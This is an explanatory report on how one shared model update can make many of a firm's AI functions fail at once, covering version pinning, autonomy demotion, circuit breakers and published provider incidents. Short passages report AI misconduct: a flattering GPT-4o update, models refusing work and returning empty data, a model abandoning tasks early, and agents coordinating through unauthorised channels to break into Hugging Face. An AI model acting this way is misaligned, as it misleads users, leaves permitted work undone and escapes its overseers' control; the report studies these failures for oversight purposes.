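# Correlated failures after a shared AI model update, and circuit breakers for fleets of AI agents

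## How organisations run many functions on one AI model

A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, and one model can do very different office jobs. It can decide whether a customer gets a refund, match an invoice to a purchase order or sort complaints by urgency, depending on the instructions and data that come with each request. Most businesses rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than train their own. Once a firm has the contract, the security review and some staff who know the model, a tenth job costs much less to set up than the first, so dozens of jobs can end up on the same model. A change to the model reaches all of them, so a bad change can make many jobs go wrong on the same day. The firm then needs a way to notice this and to stop those jobs together.

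A *function* is one automated job with its own inputs, outputs and owner, such as refund approval. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools (a payment system, a database, an email account) as well as returning text. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for running networks and computer systems, uses "agentic" for a system that keeps track of its state from step to step, picks its own tools or actions and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval along the way. The *fleet* is all the agents an organisation runs, or those that share a model. Measuring or controlling something at *portfolio level* means doing it across all functions together. For example, the firm's total number of wrong decisions per day is a portfolio figure, while the refund team's error rate covers only one function.

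Nobody seems to have a good count of agent fleets. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* cites a February 2026 Microsoft report that 80% of Fortune 500 companies run active agents, and puts the share with formal security controls at 47%. Microsoft sells agent software, though, and a company with one small agent presumably counts the same as one with hundreds.

### What counts as a model update

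A *model update* is any change to the shared model, or to the systems that serve it, that can alter the model's behaviour. Most of that behaviour comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the provider adjusts during training, but the software between the weights and the customer can also affect it.

An update is easiest to miss when new weights are put behind an existing model name. Providers offer aliases, names that point to whatever version is current. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists switches of the model behind the name "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production work. Google has Gemini aliases that automatically move to the newest stable version. Resellers can also switch models. Under Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, calls to Gemini 3.6 Flash go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026. Databricks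 redirects calls to give customers more time when a model's maker retires it at short notice, and only if the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. Old requests normally still run on a backwards-compatible model, but they may get different answers.

Firms that would rather keep their current model have to switch when the provider retires it, because requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. It gave notice for GPT-5 on June 11, 2026 and set the shutdown for December 11. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 that the model would be retired, and retired it on November 30.

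The replacement can also differ in the settings it accepts. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. A firm that lowered the temperature on Sonnet 4.5 to get more consistent decisions loses that control in every function that used it when the firm moves to the recommended successor, Sonnet 5.5.

Then there are changes around the weights:

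- The *system prompt* is a block of standing instructions that goes ahead of each request.
- *Filters*, also called safety classifiers, screen requests or answers.
- A *router* decides which server or model handles a request.
- *Inference software* runs the weights and turns their output into text.

On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its inference software, without changing the weights. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how the two models processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A function that reads scanned invoices could have given different results before and after that fix, even though the model name stayed the same. A firm can also cause a model update itself, since editing a system prompt shared by all its functions affects every one of them.

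### What version pinning fixes

The standard defence is *version pinning*, in which the firm names one exact version of the model in each request so that the provider cannot quietly substitute another. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and an updated version gets a new ID. Engineers cannot always tell from the format of a name whether it is pinned, because "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version but "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the most recent dated version.

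A provider can still change the software that serves a pinned model. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as parts that can change. The sampling logic picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to act differently. The differences are probably minor for most uses, but they may not be for a function that compares a score with a fixed cut-off, because a small shift in the score can flip the decision.

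Pinning a model version also works only for a limited time. Microsoft's Azure cloud lets customers choose an upgrade policy for each deployment (one installed copy of a model that a firm's software can call), but no policy keeps the old model permanently. A deployment can move to each new default version, with at least two weeks' notice to customers, or move only when its current version expires. If customers opt out of automatic upgrades, the deployment stops working on the day the model retires.

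Pinning gives a firm time to test the next version before depending on it. It also allows *rollback*, a return to the version that ran before the update. Azure keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date for this purpose. After that date rollback may be impossible, although OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity for a model past its shutdown. Functions pinned to the same version also lose it on the same date, so a firm that pins everything to one version and waits only postpones the day everything changes together. Staggering the moves avoids this but requires running two versions for a while.

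### Autonomy levels and the demotion rule

The harm a worse model can do depends on what each function may do without human involvement. Three levels of autonomy are enough for most purposes. For example, a refund function that can only *suggest* writes a recommendation, and a clerk makes the payment. If it can *act with approval*, it prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk agrees. If it can *act alone*, it sends the payment itself, and people check some of its decisions afterwards.

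Published schemes have more levels but usually include these three. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a lower level, at which the agent only observes, and a higher one, at which it may also delegate bounded authority to other agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a firm can give a very capable model little autonomy.

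Bilal and colleagues give the most concrete definition. They write the level of autonomy $k$ as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools the agent may use to look things up, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ the set it may use to change things, and $G_k$ the checks it cannot bypass, such as a human approval. *Demotion*, the lowering of one function's autonomy, then means that the firm takes away some write tools or adds a check. The model underneath stays exactly as it was.

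Functions typically start with little authority and gain more as they build a good record. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. To gain authority, an agent must meet set thresholds on several measures at once for a minimum period, including how often it resolves incidents correctly, how often it acts when no action was needed, and how often people override it. If its failure rate in one category of incident exceeds a threshold within a time window, the system automatically reduces its authority in that category only.

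Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, write such a rule out. For a window $W$ of consecutive outputs on one skill, the correction rate is the share that a person had to correct:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{\text{corrected outputs in } W}{\text{all outputs in } W}$$

Promotion requires that the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling, that the outputs pass an automatic quality score where the firm has one, and that a person has authorised the step on record. Demotion happens without human approval as soon as the correction rate exceeds a limit or the inputs differ too much from what the system has seen before. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections can mean either good work or a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend planting test cases to find out which. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, tested the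 quality scoring and a way of recovering from drift, but not the proposed promotion rule.

Other papers also combine slow promotion with fast demotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, recommends three to eight work cycles at a level before promotion, depending on the level. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or two consecutive cycles with too many errors, and any team member can trigger it without formal approval. *Soei* (2026) describes automatic demotion of coding agents for each class of task, such as after a model upgrade that worsens a score.

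All these schemes share a core. People or tests check $n_i$ decisions of function $i$ over some period and find $k_i$ of them wrong, and the firm demotes the function when

$$\frac{k_i}{n_i} > d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a limit set in advance for that function. This is the demotion rule in its basic form. Only the function's own record enters into it, and a function whose neighbours have all started to fail keeps its autonomy until its own count crosses the line.

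### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Software engineers have long had an automatic device for cutting off something that fails, and they named it after the electrical circuit breaker. Suppose an online shop's program calls a payment service for every order. A *circuit breaker* sits between the two and is always in one of three states:

- **Closed** is the normal state. Calls go through, as current flows through a closed circuit, and the breaker counts the failures.
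- **Open** follows when failures pass a threshold. The breaker now refuses every call at once, which spares the shop from waiting on a dead service and gives the service room to recover.
- **Half-open** follows after a set time. The breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes again, and if they fail it goes back to open.

This kind of breaker reacts to failures that a computer can detect automatically, such as an error message or a call that never returns. But an AI model that approves the wrong refund still gives a well-formed answer. A breaker for AI functions therefore needs another signal, which often comes from people checking a sample of decisions.

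Stock exchanges also use the term "circuit breaker" for a halt in trading. In the United States, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Late in the session, only the 20% rule applies. Regulators introduced the first version after the crash of October 1987. These halts are in some ways the closer model for a fleet of AI agents, because a market-wide fall triggers them and they cover every share, including those of companies with nothing wrong with them.

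An *aggregate circuit breaker* applies that idea to functions by automatically restricting many of them at once when a portfolio-level signal crosses a threshold. Malik describes one alongside the demotion of single categories. If the overall failure rate spikes, the system can drop to advisory mode, in which agents only suggest actions and people carry them out. A *trip* is the moment a breaker acts, and a false trip is one with no real fault behind it.

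A *kill switch* is a command, usually given by a person, that stops a fleet or a model outright. A circuit breaker acts by a rule fixed beforehand and may restrict them rather than stop them, for instance by requiring approvals. In both cases, the *fallback* is whatever does the work in the meantime: people, fixed rules, an older version or another model. "Circuit breakers" is also the name of a different technique, which trains models to break off harmful outputs.

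### The example firm

The calculations from here on use an invented firm with invented numbers. The firm runs 40 functions on one model. Each function acts alone and makes 1,000 decisions a day, so the fleet makes 40,000. Before any update, 2% of each function's decisions are wrong, which is 20 a day per function and 800 across the firm.

Each day, people audit 200 randomly chosen decisions per function after the fact. At a 2% error rate, they can expect to find about 4 errors in each function's sample, give or take a few by chance. Across the firm, they audit 8,000 decisions a day and find about 160 errors. The firm has enough staff for 12,000 reviews a day, counting both audits and approvals, so it has 4,000 to spare on an ordinary day.

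## How one model change makes many functions worse

When a customer requests a refund, the firm's software combines the customer's message with the order record and the refund instructions, and sends it all to the model provider. The provider runs this input through its router, model, sampling logic and filters, then returns an answer. The firm's software looks in the answer for something like "decision: approve", applies its own rules and calls the payment system. A change on the provider's side can alter the text that any function gets back, but whether the altered text does damage depends on the firm's side, which is different for every function.

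One model change rarely looks like a single fault. If a model's answers become a little longer and friendlier, a complaint-sorting function might rate complaints as less urgent, an invoice function might crash on an unexpected opening sentence, and a function that drafts letters might improve. The three teams would then report two seemingly unrelated problems and one improvement.

### Right answers that become wrong

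A new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old version got right. Researchers call each such case a *negative flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of test cases, $y_i$ is the right answer to case $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}}$ are the answers of the two versions. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. Positive flips go the other way, from wrong to right, and average accuracy reflects only the difference between the two:

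$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} + \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

Suppose that in the invented firm a new version corrects 15 of the refund function's 20 daily errors but makes 10 new ones on decisions the old version got right. Errors fall to 15 a day and accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5%, but 10 of the 15 errors are new. People tend to build their checks around the errors they know. If the old model struggled with refunds in foreign currencies, a clerk probably checks those by now, and nobody checks the decisions that the new version gets wrong.

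The same arithmetic applies across functions. If daily errors fall from 20 to 14 in each of 30 functions and rise from 20 to 35 in each of the other ten, the invented firm's total falls from 800 to 770. Its overall accuracy looks slightly better, but those ten functions have 75% more errors than the day before.

It is hard to say how common negative flips are in business use. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in updates within several families of open models, with the highest rates above 60%. Those models are now old, and the highest rates may overstate the problem, since on tasks such as summarisation a slightly lower score can count as a flip. Flips were more frequent when the new version was only a little better than the old one, so a nearly unchanged score is weak evidence that an update is harmless.

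A firm also can't easily tell in advance which answers will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available while the model runs on three families of tasks, and found none that works for all three. Without such a signal, a firm can't simply send the risky cases to people and let the rest through. (The paper divides the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, so its rates are higher than the formula above would give. If the old model was right half the time, they are twice as high.)

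A tester can run saved cases through both versions of the model, but one run per case isn't enough, because a model may answer the same question differently on two tries. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which a single run missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed. A better test runs every case several times on each version and compares the pass rates. The tester then shuffles the version labels to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

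### Output that the next program cannot read

A program that expects only "yes" or "no" may stop if the answer begins with "Sure, here is my assessment", which a human clerk would read without trouble. The program may instead treat anything other than "yes" as a no, which is worse because nobody gets an error message.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* studied moves between versions of commercial models. On a test of how well models follow instructions, the latest move lowered the score by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Loose scoring usually ignores extras such as an added first line, so most of the drop seems to have come from how the answers were presented. Business software is generally closer to the strict scorer, so a firm whose staff test the new version by chatting with it may conclude that nothing has changed.

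*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives examples of such changes from a small manual test of Claude versions. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Tasks that needed JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, drifted more than others. One database function passed every test on Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may have been the cause, but randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

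Tool calls can fail in the same way. To pay a refund, an agent sends the payment system a short structured message with an order number and an amount. If a new version of the model writes "€40.00" where the old one wrote 40.00, the payment system will probably reject the message and somebody will look into it. If it writes 4000 because it now counts in cents, the customer gets €4,000 instead of €40.

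Formatting was also an issue in the first big public argument about model drift. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported that some results had become much worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the study originally counted such code as not directly executable without checking whether it was correct. The test on prime numbers contained only primes, so a model that had switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" appeared to have lost the ability to identify them.

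Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about capability. But a firm that automatically runs code the model writes still has a broken function. For that firm, the difference between a lost ability and a change in formatting matters mostly for the repair. A few lines of software can strip out formatting marks, but a model that has lost an ability has to be replaced.

### Refusals, unfinished work and haste

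A refusal that people would easily recognise in a chat window can look like ordinary data in an automated function. *Test Before You Deploy* found that Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns on a task for which Haiku 3.5 had produced the data. An empty record can be valid, so a function that screens payments might pass it on as "nothing suspicious found".

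Refusals can also come from the provider's safeguards. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes hidden measures that Anthropic used for two days after launching its model Fable 5 in June 2026. When a request was about building advanced language models, these measures could alter the prompt or steer the model's behaviour without telling the user. Anthropic said they affected about 0.03% of traffic and under 0.1% of organisations. It dropped the practice on June 10 and has since called it a mistake. Few office functions would have triggered these safeguards, but a customer whose function did could not tell whether a bad answer came from a safeguard or from the model itself.

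Some models accept a task and then stop too early. The same iXBT article reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 quit open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software that runs the agent reduced the early stops, so a firm that notices the problem may be able to fix it itself.

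The opposite change, towards acting too soon, is more dangerous for functions that act alone. InfoQ (2026) reports an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account of the period does not confirm all her claims. A refund function that changed in the same way would pay before reading the order history.

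### The flattering GPT-4o

The best-documented change in a model's disposition came from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

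OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and relied on the evaluations and the user trial. It used user approval both to help train the model and to help decide whether to release it, so a fault that consisted of pleasing users could easily get through. Firms that judge a complaints function by customer satisfaction could make the same mistake, since a model that agrees with every customer will probably score very well, and the firm may not notice the problem until it checks the total refunded.

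By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI reports no figures for businesses that used GPT-4o in automated functions, so the fault and its timing are better documented than the harm.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, calls this kind of failure a *silent model update*. A provider changes the weights and behaviour changes with them, but no change event appears in the customer's records. Most firms log changes to their software so that they can check what they changed recently when something breaks, and after a silent update they find no entry that explains the failure. Iyer's public example is the drift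 that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) makes the same point about change control and proposes the drastic remedy of suspending every affected agent after a new model version until it passes its checks again. This would stop all 40 of the example firm's functions at each release, and it would work only if the firm knew about the release. Iyer recommends that firms build a change detector, which looks for altered behaviour directly, instead of relying on a record of announced changes. That seems more practical, although it leaves open how much altered behaviour should count as a change.

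### The same average with a wider spread

Iyer also describes a failure that a check of averages would miss. One team's model produces a number that another team's software uses, and an update increases the number's spread without changing its average. Nobody sends out a notice because the format stays the same. The second team's software then starts to fail occasionally and appears to have its own bug. Iyer calls this *silent boundary contract drift*, where the "contract" is what each team expects from the data at the boundary between them.

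Suppose a function in the invented firm scores refund requests for fraud risk from 0 to 100, and a fixed rule blocks every request above 70. If the scores of honest customers follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the usual measure of spread), the share of them that a cut-off $c$ blocks is

$$P(\text{score} > c) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the rule blocks 2.3% of honest customers. If an update raises the standard deviation to 12.5 and leaves the average at 50, it blocks 5.5%. Out of 1,000 honest requests, the firm now turns away 55 instead of 23, and a chart of the average score is a flat line.

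Iyer rates how well a typical team that works mainly with AI would handle this failure, and gives it one point out of six. The scale gives up to two points each for detecting the failure, containing it and finding someone responsible. No alarm goes off because every score stays within its declared limits, and neither team owns the boundary. The team gets its one point for rolling the model back by hand once somebody has found the cause. Software that expects some variation in its input would raise the rating to three.

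These ratings come from rules that Iyer wrote and applied to imagined teams. Three engineering managers recognised most of the scenarios, which is weak support. The public example, Robodebt, also matches the mechanism only loosely. This Australian government scheme treated averaged income estimates as people's actual income and raised about 1.76 billion dollars in unlawful debts. Iyer concedes that no learned model produced those estimates, and there was no update either. The mechanism is mathematically sound, but it lacks a good recorded case.

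### Faults in the software around the model

In most of the other published cases, the weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers became worse for some users in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped.

The longest-lasting fault was in the router. From August 5 it sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share was lower on other companies'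 cloud services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Meanwhile, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer or syntax errors in code. The third fault arose when Anthropic rewrote its sampling code and exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next piece of text. Engineers had trouble diagnosing it because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

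Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with the traffic change made that day. The problems also lasted longer on some models than on others. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes Anthropic's status page on his blog, gives 56.5 hours for Opus 4 and 4.1 and almost a month for Sonnet 4. Two functions in one firm could therefore have been affected for very different lengths of time if they used different models.

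Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex were harder to explain. They followed the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, and a team spent a week looking for the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small faults and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising long conversations reduced accuracy. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two stray newline characters in the requests, which turned out to be harmless. A firm whose functions got slightly worse that month could have spent a long time looking for the cause.

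In 2026 the trouble came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces a new wave of complaints to three of them:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, because long waits had made the program appear frozen.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing so.
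- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

The line about length is an example of what Iyer calls *prompt-change propagation*, where a prompt edit that takes almost no effort changes behaviour in many places downstream. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. All three changes affected only Claude Code and two related products, so customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. But any firm that uses one system prompt for all its functions can cause the same problem in its own systems in an afternoon.

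| Change | Began | Repaired | Days | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o (OpenAI) | April 24, 2025 | about April 29 | 5 | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o |
| Misrouted requests (Anthropic) | August 5, 2025 | September 4 (fix complete on Bedrock September 18) | 30–44 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output (Anthropic) | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
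| Compiler bug (Anthropic) | August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both) | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | 9–18 | Haiku 3.5, probably some requests to other models |
| Less reasoning by default (Anthropic) | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Lost reasoning (Anthropic) | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
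| Length limit in prompt (Anthropic) | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Users of three Claude models in Claude Code |

The table probably makes repair look quicker than it usually is, because providers write up only the faults they have found. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) gives a second-hand account, with little detail, of another case in which two bugs made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for 48 hours in May 2026.

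Suppose the routing fault hits all 40 functions of the invented firm equally and causes errors in a quarter of the decisions it misroutes. If it misroutes 0.8% of decisions, each function has 8 misrouted decisions a day and 2 extra errors on top of its usual 20, which no team would notice. If it misroutes 16% for a full day, each function has 160 misrouted decisions and 40 extra errors. Errors would triple in every function at once, and the firm would make 1,600 more wrong decisions than on a normal day.

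The equal spread is an assumption. Sticky routing suggests that the damage was uneven, with one function stuck on a bad server while another ran normally. The published cases can't confirm the assumption because they count requests, sessions or users across a provider's customers. Measuring how closely errors in one firm's functions move together would require records of those functions over the same days. Firms could collect such records from their own audits, but they have little reason to publish them.

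### Why uptime and latency look normal

Most firms already monitor their software, usually by tracking uptime (whether the service answers at all), latency (how long it takes) and the share of requests that end in an error code. These measures cover only the delivery of an answer, so a wrong refund decision produces the same readings as a right one.

Latency can improve while answers get worse. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning in March 2026 to make it faster, so the mistake would have appeared as an improvement on a latency chart. During the Codex investigation, Tibo found no clear rise in latency, which had fallen over time, and the main product figures showed no immediate sign of a problem. Cost can be a better clue. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage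 limits sooner than expected.

More advanced monitors compare a model's current behaviour with its past behaviour, and an update can make these monitors unreliable too. *Recursive Governance* warns that the stored baseline describes the old version. After an update, the monitor may raise alarms over harmless differences, or it may keep running and give a false sense of coverage.

Outages are much easier to detect. On July 25, 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI disrupted logins and other basic services for ChatGPT, Codex and business customers, in two periods of 51 and 34 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reports full recovery within three hours of the first errors. OpenAI also describes another incident, in which a configuration change made Codex reject valid requests with code 429, which normally means "too many requests", and slowed other services. Ordinary monitoring would have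 caught both incidents. The damage from an outage is also mostly delay, because a refund function that gets no answer doesn't pay any refunds.

The public notices such failures within minutes, too. Downdetector, a service of the network-testing company Ookla, counts reports from users who can't reach a website or app. On a Thursday in early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had trouble within about an hour and a half. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* gives Downdetector's peaks for the United States as almost 38,000 reports for ChatGPT, 1,417 for Claude, about 1,400 for Grok and about 435 for Gemini. The counts depend on how many people use each service and how many of them report problems, so they don't rank the outages by severity. They also include few reports of worse output, because automated functions never report to an outage website and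 people seldom go to one over a wrong answer.

An outage caused by a model's retirement can still lead to worse output. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that four in five genuine moves away from retired models came after the old model had stopped responding. The share was higher where providers had given less notice. These developers need a working replacement quickly and can no longer run the old model beside the new one to look for negative flips.

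## Common cause, contagion and coincidence

Suppose eight of the invented firm's 40 functions get worse on the same Tuesday. The provider may have changed the model they all use. Or the function that reads supplier invoices may have started recording wrong amounts, which the other seven then used in their own work. The eight may also have got worse for unrelated reasons.

In a *common-cause failure*, several functions fail because one shared component changed or broke. *Contagion* is a failure that passes from one agent to another through messages, data, code or credentials. In a *coincidence*, separate faults happen to occur in the same period. The repair depends on which of these happened. Rolling back the model fixes a bad update, but it leaves wrong amounts in the database, where they go on causing errors, and it doesn't fix separate local faults.

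### How to tell them apart

The repeated test for negative flips can also identify a bad update. The firm replays saved inputs from the eight functions on the old and new versions of the model. If most of the eight make the new errors only on the new version, the update caused them. If both versions do badly on Tuesday's inputs and well on Monday's, the inputs changed, perhaps because of a new tax rule or a wave of unusual orders. The changed inputs are still a common cause, but rolling back the model won't help. A replay can miss rare serving faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests, because every replayed request may reach a healthy server. In that case, the firm can check functions that use another provider's model. If those stayed normal on Tuesday, the shared model is the most likely cause.

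A bad update tends to reach all the functions it affects at about the same time, while contagion usually starts in one function and spreads along the links to the next. Cutting a link is a better test than comparing the timing. The firm gives one of the seven later functions invoice amounts that a person has checked, without changing the model. If that function's errors stop, they came from upstream.

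Contagion can start without an update. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in the company's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

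For coincidence, the firm can calculate how much bad luck to expect. Even when nothing is wrong, about 2% of the daily audit samples, which usually contain about 4 errors, have nine or more. With 40 independent functions:

- three or more functions have such a sample on the same day about once in 22 days
- five or more do about once in 840 days
- eight or more do about once in a million days

If all eight functions had nine or more errors on that Tuesday, the firm can rule out unlucky samples, but not yet eight real, unrelated faults. To rule those out, it has to check each function for a separate local cause, such as an edited prompt or a new clerk.

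Mixed cases are also possible. An update might break only the invoice function, whose wrong amounts then spread to the other functions. The replay would then point to the new version and the clean inputs to the invoice function, both correctly.

A firm that tracks only its total number of errors can't tell a common cause from contagion. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that a hidden common factor, failures that trigger other failures, and agents that respond to one another's behaviour all produce the same pattern in aggregate data. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so they recommend deliberate variation, for instance in which agents may send messages to which. A firm could also keep a few randomly chosen functions on the old model version for a week after each update. If only the updated functions get worse, the firm can attribute the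 problem to the update.

### How much averaging helps

An insurer that covers thousands of houses can predict its yearly claims fairly well, because fires in different towns are mostly independent. For a firm with 40 functions, total losses are harder to predict the more strongly the functions' losses are correlated.

Suppose the daily loss of every function has the same variance $s^2$, and any two functions' losses have the same correlation $r$. A correlation of 0 means that the losses have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they move in step. The variance of the sum over $K$ functions consists of $K$ variances of size $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of size $rs^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the variance of the average loss:

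$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{Ks^2 + K(K-1)rs^2}{K^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right]$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the fleet grows, but the first term doesn't. If the losses were independent, the variance would be $s^2/K$, so the number of independent functions that would give the same variance is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/K} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

For 40 functions with $r = 0.2$, this is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. The firm maintains 40 functions but gets only as much diversification as four or five independent ones would provide. Adding more functions hardly helps, because the value can't exceed 5 however many there are.

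| Correlation $r$ | Effective number for 40 functions | Limit for a very large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | none |
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On most days, the firm wouldn't notice a correlation of 0.2. Suppose that on 1% of days a fault in the shared model triples every function's errors at the invented firm from 20 to 60, and that on all other days the functions are completely independent. The correlation over the whole period is then about 0.44, and the 40 functions provide as much diversification as 2.2 independent ones. All of that correlation comes from the rare bad days. If those days fall at random, more than a third of 100-day stretches contain none, and a firm that measured $r$ in such a stretch would get a figure close to zero.

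### The loss that a larger fleet does not remove

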